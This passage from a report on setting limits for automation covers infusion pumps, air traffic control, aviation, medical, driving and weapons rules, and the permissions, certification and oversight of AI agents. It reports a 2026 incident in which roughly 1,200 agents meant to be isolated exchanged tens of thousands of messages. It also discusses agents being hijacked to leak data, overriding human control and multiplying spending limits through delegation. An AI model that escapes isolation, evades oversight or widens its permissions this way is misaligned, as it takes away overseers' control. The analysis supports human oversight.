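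*Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, 2025) reports that controllers differed in their complexity ratings but reliably identified the simplest and most complex flights. Complexity seemed to depend mostly on possible interactions with other aircraft. Controllers' ability to identify the simplest flights is enough to set a cautious limit, under which the computer handles only the clearly simple flights and people handle the rest.

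Getting controllers to accept a particular division of flights has been harder. In a simulation reported in *Flight-Based Control Allocation* (de Rooij, Tisza and Borst, 2024), six working controllers found the concept acceptable, but almost all of them departed from the initial allocation. *Flight Allocation in Shared Human-Automation en-Route Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, Borst and colleagues, 2021) reports that participants delegated most flights after giving them a direct, conflict-free path, and kept those that needed a new altitude or an unusual route. In de Rooij's last and most realistic experiment, controllers preferred an allocation based on interactions between flights to one based on traffic flows, and the interaction-based allocation was slightly more efficient.

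*Developing a complexity-based flight allocator* (Verkade, 2026) describes an algorithm that divides flights between a human controller and automation, mainly by counting the interactions it predicts for each flight. In simulations with real traffic data, it consistently gave the more complex flights to the human controller. But the two professional controllers who tried it reassigned many flights by hand and reported low trust in both the algorithm and the automation.

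These experiments are small, and they are better evidence of what controllers will accept than of safety. They also leave difficult cases that a written limit must cover. A basic flight stops being basic when another aircraft has to climb through its altitude, so the limit must specify who takes over and how soon. Dividing flights between a controller and a computer also creates mixed conflicts, in which each is responsible for one of two converging aircraft. Separate complexity ratings for the two flights don't determine who should resolve the conflict.

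A collision would be just as deadly on a simple flight as on a complex one. The limit therefore makes sense only if the computer very rarely makes mistakes with simple flights, and someone has to measure how often it does.

### Risk matrices can reverse the order

Many organisations rate risks on a grid called a risk matrix, with probability on one side, severity on the other, and a rating of low, medium or high in each cell. In 2008, the risk analyst Tony Cox showed that risk matrices can put risks in the wrong order, so a designer who sets the level of automation directly from one could set it wrongly.

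Take the smallest grid, with two rows and two columns. Probability and severity each run from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as low. The rating is low if both are low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise. Suppose also that the two numbers always add up to 0.75, so worse outcomes are rarer.

| Probability | Severity | Rating | Probability × severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.05 | Medium | 0.035 |
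| 0.375 | 0.375 | Low | 0.141 |
| 0.05 | 0.70 | Medium | 0.035 |

The decision rated low has four times the risk of the other two. Under these assumptions, every decision rated low is riskier than every decision rated medium, so a designer would do better by tossing a coin than by using the ratings.

The example is extreme, but severe accidents are usually rarer than minor ones, especially where engineers have worked to prevent them. A finer grid reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because each cell still groups different risks together. Designers who have reasonable estimates of probability and severity should multiply them. Those without a probability estimate can still base the limit on the worst plausible harm, as in the pump example, though this will sometimes be too strict.

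### Small decisions that add up

A machine can stay within a limit on every decision and still do something the limit was meant to prevent. Suppose the hospital allows a pump to raise the infusion rate by up to 10% without approval, because 10% is a small change. Eight 10% increases in a row would more than double the rate (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14).

Shneiderman's pump also has a maximum total dose, because a lockout of 6 minutes still allows ten doses an hour, or 40 in four hours. A written limit should set a similar maximum for anything that can build up. The hospital should count the total for each patient rather than each pump, because otherwise a second pump would start again from zero.

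### One fault in 400 pumps

In the pump table, a single instance of any of the first four decisions affects one person, but a fault in the software could affect every patient whose pump runs it.

Suppose each of the 400 pumps has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of giving a harmful dose. The expected number of harmed patients is then

400 × 1/10,000 = 0.04 per day

If the pumps fail independently, the chance that three or more patients are harmed on the same day is about 1 in 100,000. If a shared fault makes all the pumps fail together, the average is still 0.04 patients harmed per day, but 400 are harmed at once on one day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. The staff could probably rescue three patients, but not 400.

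Each dose carries the same risk in both cases, so a limit based only on the risk of one decision would not distinguish between them. Designers should instead rate how many people a single fault could affect. Knight Capital lost money through this kind of fault, when one error affected trade after trade.

Lowering the level of automation may not help, because nurses who had to approve thousands of routine doses would soon stop checking them. The hospital could instead update ten pumps first and wait before updating the rest, and a separate program could block further doses if unusually many patients were breathing slowly. Shneiderman's design includes a control centre that monitors hundreds of pumps, which could reveal a pattern that no nurse on a single ward would see. However, if the centre can also change the pumps' settings, it becomes another possible source of a shared fault.

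### Can a level describe shared work?

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) argue in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that levels of automation are an inadequate basis for designing teams of people and machines, because they don't account for how the members depend on one another. For example, a pump that stops the morphine and sounds an alarm is at level 7 whether or not anyone is near enough to hear it.

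Shneiderman objects that a single scale treats every gain in automation as a loss of human control. A phone camera sets the focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer still chooses the picture and can tap the screen to correct the focus. Shneiderman therefore puts automation and human control on separate axes, and the pump with a trigger and dosing software is high on both.

EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* summarises further criticisms discussed by the engineering researcher David Kaber, including that levels don't identify who is responsible for the outcome. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber still wants to refine the levels rather than abandon them, because they are handy and nobody has a better replacement. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that a model that predicts poorly isn't handy. They recall a 2014 workshop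 on automated drilling where a speaker asked whether anyone found levels useful, and nobody said yes. Sheridan, who helped devise the ten levels, said in 2000 that he was surprised by how seriously people had taken them.

These are convincing reasons not to give a whole machine one level, but weaker reasons not to set a limit on each decision. *Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2018) divides autonomy into five functions (perceiving, modelling the situation, choosing goals, planning and adapting), any of which a person or a machine can perform. eVTOL News goes further and argues that a machine either does a given task autonomously or is supervised, with nothing in between. On both views, a designer should say who does what in each part of the work.

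Permissions and duties can express complexity and risk as a written limit better than a number can. The next table lists them for stopping and restarting the morphine, again with illustrative details.

| | May | Must | Must not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump | Stop the morphine when breathing slows | Sound the alarm and display the recent breathing rate | Restart the morphine by itself |
| Nurse | Restart the morphine after examining the patient | Reach the bedside within three minutes | Restart it from another room |
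| Hospital | Change the breathing threshold if the evidence supports it | Have enough nurses on duty | Update every pump at once |

This identifies who is responsible and how the pump and the nurse depend on each other. It can also include limits on people, which a scale of machine authority leaves out. For example, Shneiderman describes an aircraft that prevents its pilot from engaging reverse thrust until a landing-gear gauge shows that the wheels are on the ground.

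Permissions and duties don't fully answer Johnson and colleagues, because no designer can list every way in which a nurse and a pump might need to help each other. Writing down a duty also doesn't ensure that anyone can carry it out. If two alarms go off at opposite ends of a ward, one nurse can't reach both patients within three minutes. Before relying on that duty, the hospital would have to measure how often its nurses arrive in time, both day and night.

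## What limits do safety rules already set?

Regulators already limit what machines may do in aircraft, hospitals, cars and weapons, but few do it the way the National Research Council panel proposed. The FAA's clause on high-risk decisions specifies a level of automation. Other regulators limit where a machine may operate or what kind of software may do a critical job, and several let the machine decide as long as a person can step in.

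### European aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft designs in the EU. Its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024) classifies AI mainly by who decides.

| EASA level | Who chooses the action | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| 1A and 1B: assistance | The person, with the AI's help | The person |
| 2A: cooperation | Either, following a fixed division of tasks | Either, and the person can override the AI |
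| 2B: collaboration | Either, and they can redivide the tasks as they go | Either, and the person can override the AI |
| 3A: advanced automation with a safeguard | The AI | The AI, while a person monitors it remotely |
| 3B: advanced automation without one | The AI | The AI, with no user involved |

A Level 1 system may recommend an action but not take it, so the step from Level 1 to Level 2 falls almost exactly at the panel's upper limit. EASA doesn't treat that step as a limit, and its guidance covers both levels. The guidance isn't binding, though EASA can apply parts of it to a particular certification project.

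EASA limits machine learning according to how much damage a failure could do. Aviation engineers give each component an assurance level, which determines how rigorously they have to develop and check it. On an aircraft, level A is for components whose failure could be catastrophic, B for hazardous failures, C for major ones and D for minor ones. EASA will initially refuse supervised learning, in which a model trains on labelled examples, at level A or B or at the equivalent levels in air traffic control. It will accept unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled examples, only at level D. Engineers can normally lower a component's level if an independent backup would cover its failure, but EASA doesn't allow this for components that contain machine learning.

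Under EASA's limit, an AI that only recommended a turn for two converging airliners would be unacceptable if its failure could contribute to a collision and so put the AI at one of the top levels. An AI that changed a radio frequency by itself could be acceptable if a wrong frequency had only minor effects. EASA therefore restricts some advice that the panel would have allowed. This is a sensible precaution, given how often wrong advice misled pilots and doctors in experiments.

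EASA bases the limit on uncertainty about the technology as well as on risk. It has little operating experience with machine learning, and there are no agreed methods yet for showing that the most critical components are safe. It will revisit the limit as experience grows.

Binding rules are still some way off. In November 2025, EASA published a proposal, NPA 2025-07. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes it as the first step in EASA's rulemaking. The terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on the guidance for Levels 1 and 2. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the proposal keeps an initial limit on criticality and forbids safety-related AI from learning while in service. Developers would have to retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a controlled change. A planned second proposal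 would connect these requirements to existing aviation rules.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a draft of its next concept paper, which extends the guidance to Level 3, where the user may be remote or absent. The comment period closed on 12 August. In a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) still listed both documents as proposals.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a much stricter rule. It told Halldale that people must remain "the sole decision-making authority" and warned against giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. That would cap all such decisions at level 4 and rule out automatic ground-collision avoidance. European aviation may stay close to the association's position for years anyway. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve any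 Level 2 or Level 3A system before 2035.

### Functional safety in industry

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly. For example, a light curtain has to stop a factory press when a hand reaches in. The general international standard is IEC 61508, whose second edition dates from 2010. Compliance is voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires it.

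Engineers who use IEC 61508 first work out how much a safety function has to reduce the risk. Suppose a worker would reach under a moving press once a year, and the factory can tolerate one resulting accident in 500 years. The light curtain that stops the press may then fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed. The standard groups such targets into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. A SIL 1 function may fail between once in 10 and once in 100 times, and failures have to be ten times rarer at each higher level, so the light curtain needs SIL 2.

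The SIL also determines which development methods the standard recommends. The standard's software design table lists the use of artificial intelligence to correct faults. IEC makes no recommendation for or against this technique at SIL 1, and marks it "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4. A developer can still use it at those levels by justifying it in detail and getting the assessor's agreement. The entry covers only fault correction, although people sometimes describe it as a ban on AI in safety functions.

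None of this limits how much a machine may decide. A SIL 4 function, such as the automatic shutdown of a reactor, normally acts without human approval. Functional safety responds to higher risk by requiring a more reliable machine, whereas the panel's rule requires a person to decide. The two approaches suit different decisions. Automatic action suits a light curtain, which only has to determine whether to stop a machine, because stopping is nearly always safe and a person would react far too slowly.

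A newer document, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), deals with modern AI more directly. It is a technical report, which informs engineers but sets no requirements. It sorts AI in two ways. The first is by what the AI does:

- It is part of the safety function and can make decisions automatically.
- It is part of the safety function but can't make such decisions, for example because it only runs diagnostics.
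- Engineers use it only while developing the safety function.
- It is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly.
- It is fully separated from the safety function.

The second is by how well engineers can check the technology. Existing safety standards are enough for some AI. Other AI needs additional methods, and for the rest nobody knows a suitable set of methods. These categories reflect how uncertain engineers are about the technology, rather than how uncertain its output is in a particular case.

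AI's indirect effects on safety are easy to underestimate. Suppose a neural network takes over feeding metal into the press and often causes jams, so workers reach in ten times a year instead of once. With the same light curtain, the expected accident rate rises from one in 500 years to one in 50. The safety function would have to be ten times as reliable to restore the original rate, even though the AI makes no safety decisions. ISO and IEC have been developing a follow-up, TS 22440, that would turn the report's approach into requirements.

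### Medical software

In 2014, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published a matrix for rating medical software by the patient's condition and the purpose of the software's output. Software in Category IV has the greatest potential impact on patients.

| Patient's condition | Output used to treat or diagnose | Output drives clinical management | Output informs clinical management |
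|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Not serious | II | I | I |

"Treat or diagnose" means that a person or another device will act on the output immediately or soon. Output that "drives" management guides the next step, for example by identifying which patients need urgent attention. Output that only "informs" adds to what a clinician knows without triggering immediate action.

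The matrix is probably the closest existing match to the panel's idea, because it rates software by both how large a role it plays and how sick the patient is. But it doesn't prohibit any software, and even software in category IV can reach patients, with more scrutiny. The matrix also isn't binding, although EU guidance on medical devices uses a version of it.

It also relies heavily on the difference between informing a doctor and making a diagnosis, which may be small in practice. In Hedman and colleagues' eardrum experiment, probabilities alone led many doctors and students away from a correct diagnosis. A regulator who puts such software in a low category assumes that doctors will catch its errors.

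Some medical software decides without a clinician. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. It was the first device the FDA authorised to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image. If the software finds more than mild damage, it refers the patient to an eye specialist. Otherwise it recommends another screening in 12 months.

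The trial behind the authorisation enrolled 900 patients at 10 primary care sites. The software correctly identified 87.4% of patients with the condition and 89.5% of those without it. At those rates, if 200 out of 1,000 patients had the condition, the software would miss about 25 of them and refer about 84 people without it. Such error rates would be alarming in a machine that gave injections, but they are easier to accept in screening because a mistaken referral leads to an unnecessary appointment, the disease usually develops slowly, and many people with diabetes would otherwise get no eye examination.

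The FDA also limited the software to adults with diabetes who haven't already been diagnosed with diabetic eye disease. Patients with symptoms such as persistent vision loss shouldn't use it, and neither should pregnant women, because the disease can progress quickly during pregnancy. Within these limits, the software decides by itself, but only whether to refer a patient to a specialist, who still decides on treatment.

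### Driverless cars

Rules for automated driving rely even more on operating conditions. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers cars that keep themselves in lane while the driver does something else. It binds only countries that have agreed to apply it, which don't include the United States. The car may drive itself only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing lanes. The original speed limit was 60 km/h, but an amendment in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h.

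The driver has to stay in the seat with the belt fastened. When the permitted conditions are about to end, the car signals the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car may start stopping itself, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the signal. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in that time, so the regulation works only if the car can drive safely throughout the handover. The driver's ability to step in is an extra safeguard, and the car still needs a safe action of its own when nobody responds.

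The UN's forum for vehicle rules had scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a broader regulation that would cover automated driving systems of every kind. Under the draft, the manufacturer defines the operating conditions and justifies them in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe.

California lets companies run cars with nobody at the wheel, but each company needs permits from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and must specify the conditions its cars can handle. On 11 November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo, which runs the largest US robotaxi service, from the state's freeways. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers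 who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. Waymo says the incidents near the construction site caused no injuries or collisions.

The DMV's freeway restriction applies to both of Waymo's driverless permits, for deployment and for testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) reports that it stays in place until Waymo corrects the problems. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets. Safety problems had already halted its California freeway service once that year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

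The DMV narrowed the operating conditions but not the level of automation, so the same cars, with the same software, could still make every driving decision on city streets. Paoletto reports that the DMV acted because cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective measures and restrictions. A ban on entering those zones would have been much narrower, but it would probably have failed because a car that can't reliably recognise a closure can't comply with it. A car can much more easily detect whether it is on a freeway, and an inspector can check that from a map.

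California's restriction is almost the reverse of UN Regulation No. 157, which allows automated driving only on motorway-like roads. Those roads are simpler than city streets because they have no cross traffic or pedestrians, so a limit based on complexity would favour them. But mistakes at freeway speed can do more damage, since a car at 65 mph has nearly seven times the kinetic energy it has at 25 mph. Closures also make a simple road unfamiliar, and freeway speed leaves little time to respond. Ranking roads by their usual complexity would account for neither the damage from high-speed mistakes nor the effect of closures.

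### Weapons

The US Department of Defense sets its policy in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it reissued in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That judgement can come when someone decides to activate the weapon, so nobody has to approve each target. "Appropriate" has no fixed meaning, so an inspector couldn't use the phrase alone to show that a weapon broke the rule.

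In practice, the limit is that senior officials must review and approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. Several kinds are exempt, including supervised systems that defend a ship or base against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, as long as those systems don't select people as targets. This exemption resembles the case for automatic action when a person would respond too late. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need.

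The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended, or else stop or request further instructions. The directive binds the department's own staff, but the department can rewrite it without asking Congress.

There is no comparable international rule. Governments met in Geneva in November 2026 to consider a possible basis for a future agreement, as Travers (2026) described it beforehand in *Regulating 'Killer Robots'*. On 21 November they agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft them, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), and governments left open whether the rules will be legally binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty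 mandate to opposition from the United States and Russia.

### The EU AI Act

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024), developers must design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and safety functions in some products. The people who oversee a system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
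- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

The extent of these measures depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Article 14 does not generally require a person to make or approve the decision. A machine could act at level 7, and perhaps higher, if people can realistically monitor it and step in.

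It is good that Article 14 mentions automation bias, but awareness of the bias is only weak protection against it. Planted errors still lowered the scores of the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan. The article would help more if it required developers to show how often overseers catch the machine's errors, as Green proposed for government algorithms.

One paragraph of Article 14 goes further. When a remote biometric system identifies someone, for example by matching a face in a crowd to a database, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it would be disproportionate. Apart from that exception, the rule is a true upper limit and is stricter than the panel's, which required only one person to decide.

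Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply to most high-risk uses in August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed it that summer, mainly because the technical standards were late. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Article 14 applies from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

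Article 14 will apply to aircraft only indirectly, because EU officials must take it into account when they write aviation rules. EASA's current proposal is meant to do this. The EU has now moved factory machinery to a similar arrangement, and the European Commission must write matching requirements that apply by August 2028. The 2026 regulation also narrows the definition of a safety component. Software intended only for convenience, user assistance or better performance does not qualify, even inside a regulated product. A company could therefore avoid some of the duties by describing a decision aid as assistance, if regulators accepted the description.

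An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, limits automated decisions more directly. Article 22, which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The ruling makes it harder for a company to escape the limit by having an employee approve the result without reviewing it.

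### Deciding and being able to intervene

Few of these rules require a person to make the decision. The two-person check on biometric matches does, and so does Article 22 when none of its exceptions applies. EASA's Level 2, the UN lane-keeping rule and most of Article 14 require only that a person can intervene. This protects much less against a wrong choice, but it can still be the right requirement if the decision is urgent or the harm is easy to undo.

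Most of the limits are based on risk, which regulators usually judge by the worst harm a failure could do because they rarely know how likely a failure is. Uncertainty in these rules mostly means inexperience with the technology, and none of the rules sets a threshold for the machine's own confidence. The rules address complexity only indirectly, for example when the UN chooses simple roads for automated driving. Regulators may prefer conditions such as road type because they are easier to check than a complexity score.

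| Rule | Legal force and date | What it limits | What sets the limit | Who may go beyond it | Does a person have to decide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European aviation guidance | Not binding, March 2024 | Machine learning in critical components | Severity of failure and inexperience with the technology | EASA, as experience grows | Not at Level 2, but the user must be able to override |
| IEC 61508 | Voluntary standard, 2010 | AI for correcting faults | Required integrity, which depends on risk | A developer whose reasons the assessor accepts | No |
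| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Information only, 2024 | Nothing directly | How the AI is used and how well engineers can check it | Not applicable | No |
| IMDRF matrix | Not binding, 2014 | Nothing directly; it guides the amount of scrutiny | Patient's condition and role of the output | National regulators set their own rules | No |
| FDA authorisation of IDx-DR | Binding on the maker, April 2018 | Which patients it may screen and for what | Risk | The FDA | Not for referral, but a specialist decides on treatment |
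| UN Regulation No. 157 | Binding where countries apply it, 2021; higher speeds since 2023 | Roads and speed | Risk and complexity of the road | Participating countries, by amending it | No, but the driver must be able to take over |
| California's restriction on Waymo | Binding, 11 November 2026 | Freeway driving | Risk shown by repeated incidents | The DMV, once Waymo corrects the problems | No |
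| US Directive 3000.09 | Binding within the department, January 2023 | Development and use without senior approval | Type of weapon, target and time pressure | Senior officials can approve a weapon, and the deputy secretary can waive their review | Over the use of force, but not for each target |
| AI Act, Article 14 in general | Law, applying from December 2027 or August 2028 | Designs that people can't oversee | Risk, autonomy and context | No general exception for high-risk systems | No, but people must be able to override and stop the system |
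| AI Act, Article 14 on biometric matches | Law, applying from December 2027 | Acting on an unconfirmed match | Type of use | Police, migration, border and asylum authorities, if a law allows it | Yes, at least two people |
| General Data Protection Regulation, Article 22 | Law, applying since May 2018 | Solely automated decisions | Effect on the person concerned | Organisations covered by the contract, legal or consent exceptions | Yes, unless an exception applies |

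## How are limits set for AI agents?

An AI agent is a model, usually a language model, that plans a task and carries it out through software tools. It might run programs, search the web, send emails or spend money.

The National Research Council panel's rule is hard to apply to agents, because a single agent makes decisions with very different risks. Suppose a company has an agent that arranges business trips. A search for flights can't do much harm, and the agent can cancel a refundable booking. But a non-refundable ticket for the wrong day wastes money, and nobody can take back an email to a client. The designers of a morphine pump can list its decisions and set a level for each one, but an agent chooses its own steps, so its designers can't list them all in advance.

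Agents can also act faster than people can review their actions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, or roughly one every six seconds. Even afterwards, the three investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

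### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy as how far its developers designed it to work without its user's involvement. They treat this as separate from what the agent can do. An agent whose only tool is a calculator may run all day unsupervised, while a much more capable one may ask before every step. Their scale has five levels, named after the user's role. The last column of the table applies them to the business trip.

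| User's role | What the agent does | With the business trip |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps on request and carries out its own suggestions only if the user approves | The user plans the trip and the agent suggests flights |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and the user can take over any part | The agent looks for flights while the user picks a hotel |
| Consultant | Leads the work but asks for advice and preferences | The agent plans the trip and asks how early the user is willing to leave |
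| Approver | Works alone until it gets stuck or needs consent for a consequential step | The agent asks only before it pays |
| Observer | Makes every decision, while the user can only watch or switch it off | The agent books everything and the user reads the log |

The operator role is the closest to the panel's upper limit, and Feng and colleagues think it suits high-stakes work that takes expertise. They think the approver role suits work with many low-stakes decisions, but they see two problems with it. Users may stop paying attention and approve everything, and an agent that must ask before "consequential" actions first has to recognise which actions are consequential.

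Other researchers have built on the scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the five roles to help sort a company's agents by risk, with stricter governance for the more autonomous ones.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates whether an agent may take part in an action from how independently it may do so. At the lowest of the scheme's five levels, the agent only observes. At the second, it may recommend or propose an action; at the third, it may act after a person approves; at the fourth, it may act alone within set bounds. At the fifth, it may also delegate some of its authority to other agents. The step from proposing to acting after approval is the same as the panel's step from level 4 to level 5.

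The panel's ten-level scale does not cover delegation to other machines, and such delegation creates a new way around a limit. If the travel agent may spend $500 without approval and can give ten other agents the same permission, the real limit is $5,500. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind propose in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) that an agent delegating part of a task should pass on only the permissions needed for that part. Any spending by the other agents should also count toward the original $500.

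### Certificates of autonomy

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and environment. The body could be a government institute, a non-profit organisation or a company. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", which resembles a safety case but is meant to show only that the agent stays at or below a certain level of autonomy. The body would then run its own private tests. The certificate would need renewing if the agent were given a new tool or environment.

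They suggest finding an agent's level through an "assisted evaluation". The agent first tries a set of tasks alone. If its success rate is below a chosen threshold, a user gives approvals, then advice, then more active help, until the agent reaches the threshold. If the threshold is 80%, and the travel agent arranges 60% of trips correctly alone and 85% with approvals, it would count as an approver-level agent.

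This doesn't fit the certificate's purpose very well, because the test measures capability, meaning how little help an agent needs, whereas an upper limit depends on whether the agent asks when it should. A very capable agent that always stopped for consent before paying would still be rated at observer level if it could have finished alone. A better test would give the agent tasks it can easily complete alone and count how often it asks anyway.

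Feng and colleagues also point out that an agent's level is not a reliable measure of its risk. If a user can allow a harmful result with one careless click, an approver-level agent is about as dangerous as one that needs no approval.

### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that nobody should build agents at the top of the scale. All four of them worked at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their argument goes roughly like this:

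1. Language models make errors that look correct, and they behave inconsistently.
2. The more control an agent has, the further its errors spread. It may choose the wrong tool, then base later steps on the bad result.
3. Outsiders can hijack an agent, for example by instructing it to leak confidential information, and people who trust it too much make the damage worse.
4. An agent that can write and run any code it likes may be able to override human control.
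5. Semi-autonomous agents keep some human control and so offer a better balance of benefit and risk.

They accept that more autonomous agents can be more helpful and efficient, but argue that for the most autonomous agents, the risks, above all to human life, outweigh these benefits.

It is difficult to say what counts as fully autonomous. One table of levels defines the top level as a model that creates and runs new code, which describes any ordinary coding agent. The accompanying text adds that the code must go "beyond predefined constraints", which excludes a coding agent that works inside enforced limits. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of definitions, repeats the view that no fully autonomous agents are in operation yet, which can be true only under the narrower definition. That definition also makes for the better argument, because it picks out agents that could escape correction.

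Feng and colleagues offer a partial defence of the observer level. They agree that its risks may outweigh its benefits in most cases, but they allow it where a user's involvement would make the result worse, for example because the information is too complex for the user to follow. The experiments on human-AI pairs support this for tasks at which the AI is better than people. But that is an argument about the quality of results, and Mitchell and colleagues are more worried about losing the ability to stop an agent. (Even at the observer level, Feng and colleagues keep an emergency off-switch.)

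Feng and colleagues also allow full autonomy in a closed environment, where the agent's actions can't affect the outside world. This seems less reassuring after the July 2026 incident, because OpenAI had meant to keep those agents isolated.

A third reply is that a person's approval is only one kind of control. A developer can also limit which systems an agent can reach, or have another program check its actions. An agent whose only tool is a calculator needs neither, however independently it works. Mitchell and colleagues therefore make a strong case against agents that can act outside any enforced limit, but a much weaker case that a person should approve each step.

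### Permissions for each action

In practice, developers set limits mainly by action, so one agent can have several. A policy for the travel agent might look like this:

| Action | Limit (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Search for flights and hotels | None |
| Make refundable bookings | No approval needed up to $1,000 for the whole trip |
| Buy a non-refundable ticket | The user approves the ticket and the price |
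| Email a client | The user approves the text |
| Open other employees' travel records | No access |

Official guidance takes a similar approach. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It advises organisations to restrict the tools and data an agent can reach, and to require a person's approval at defined checkpoints, such as before payments or permanent deletions. It also advises them to check that human oversight works, as Green wanted government agencies to do. The Google DeepMind researchers would similarly give agents standing permissions for low-stakes work and require approval when the stakes are high.

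An approval rule depends on the user reading the request. A limit on access works without the user's attention, as long as the agent can't get around it, but someone has to decide in advance what the agent will need. If they allow too little, the agent can't finish the job, and they will be tempted to allow too much.

### What people do with their approval

The best data on approvals come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and a coding agent called Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions from Claude Code and from other companies' software that runs on Claude. In the other companies' software, researchers could see only individual tool calls, each a single use of one tool.

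| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude Code sessions in which the user lets every action through unreviewed | About 20% for newer users, over 40% after 750 sessions |
| Stretches of work that the user interrupts | 5% for new users, about 9% for experienced ones |
| Other companies' tool calls with a person involved in some way | 73% |
| The same, on the simplest tasks | 87% |
| The same, on complex tasks | 67% |
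| Other companies' tool calls that can't be undone | 0.8% |

The three figures for human involvement are probably too high. Claude did the classifying, and when the researchers checked its work, they found that it sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

People were less involved in complex tasks, the opposite of what the panel's early wording about complexity would suggest. Anthropic gives two likely reasons: approving every step is impractical when there are many, and experienced users, who approve fewer steps individually, may take on harder tasks.

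Anthropic interprets the interruptions as a change in how people supervise agents as they gain experience, from approving each action to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the interruptions don't show that experienced users catch dangerous actions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

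Claude Code also stopped by itself to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Most of these stops had little to do with permission. In 35% of them it offered a choice of approaches, and in only 11% did it want approval before acting. Anthropic concedes that it may not be stopping at the right moments. (A language model's confidence is an unreliable guide to its errors in any case.)

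Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells agents and would benefit from looser rules, but its later data support the point. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. An approval requirement is also a weak upper limit when users can turn it off, as they often do. In the same data, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the requests, and 62% of users had either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about a type of command.

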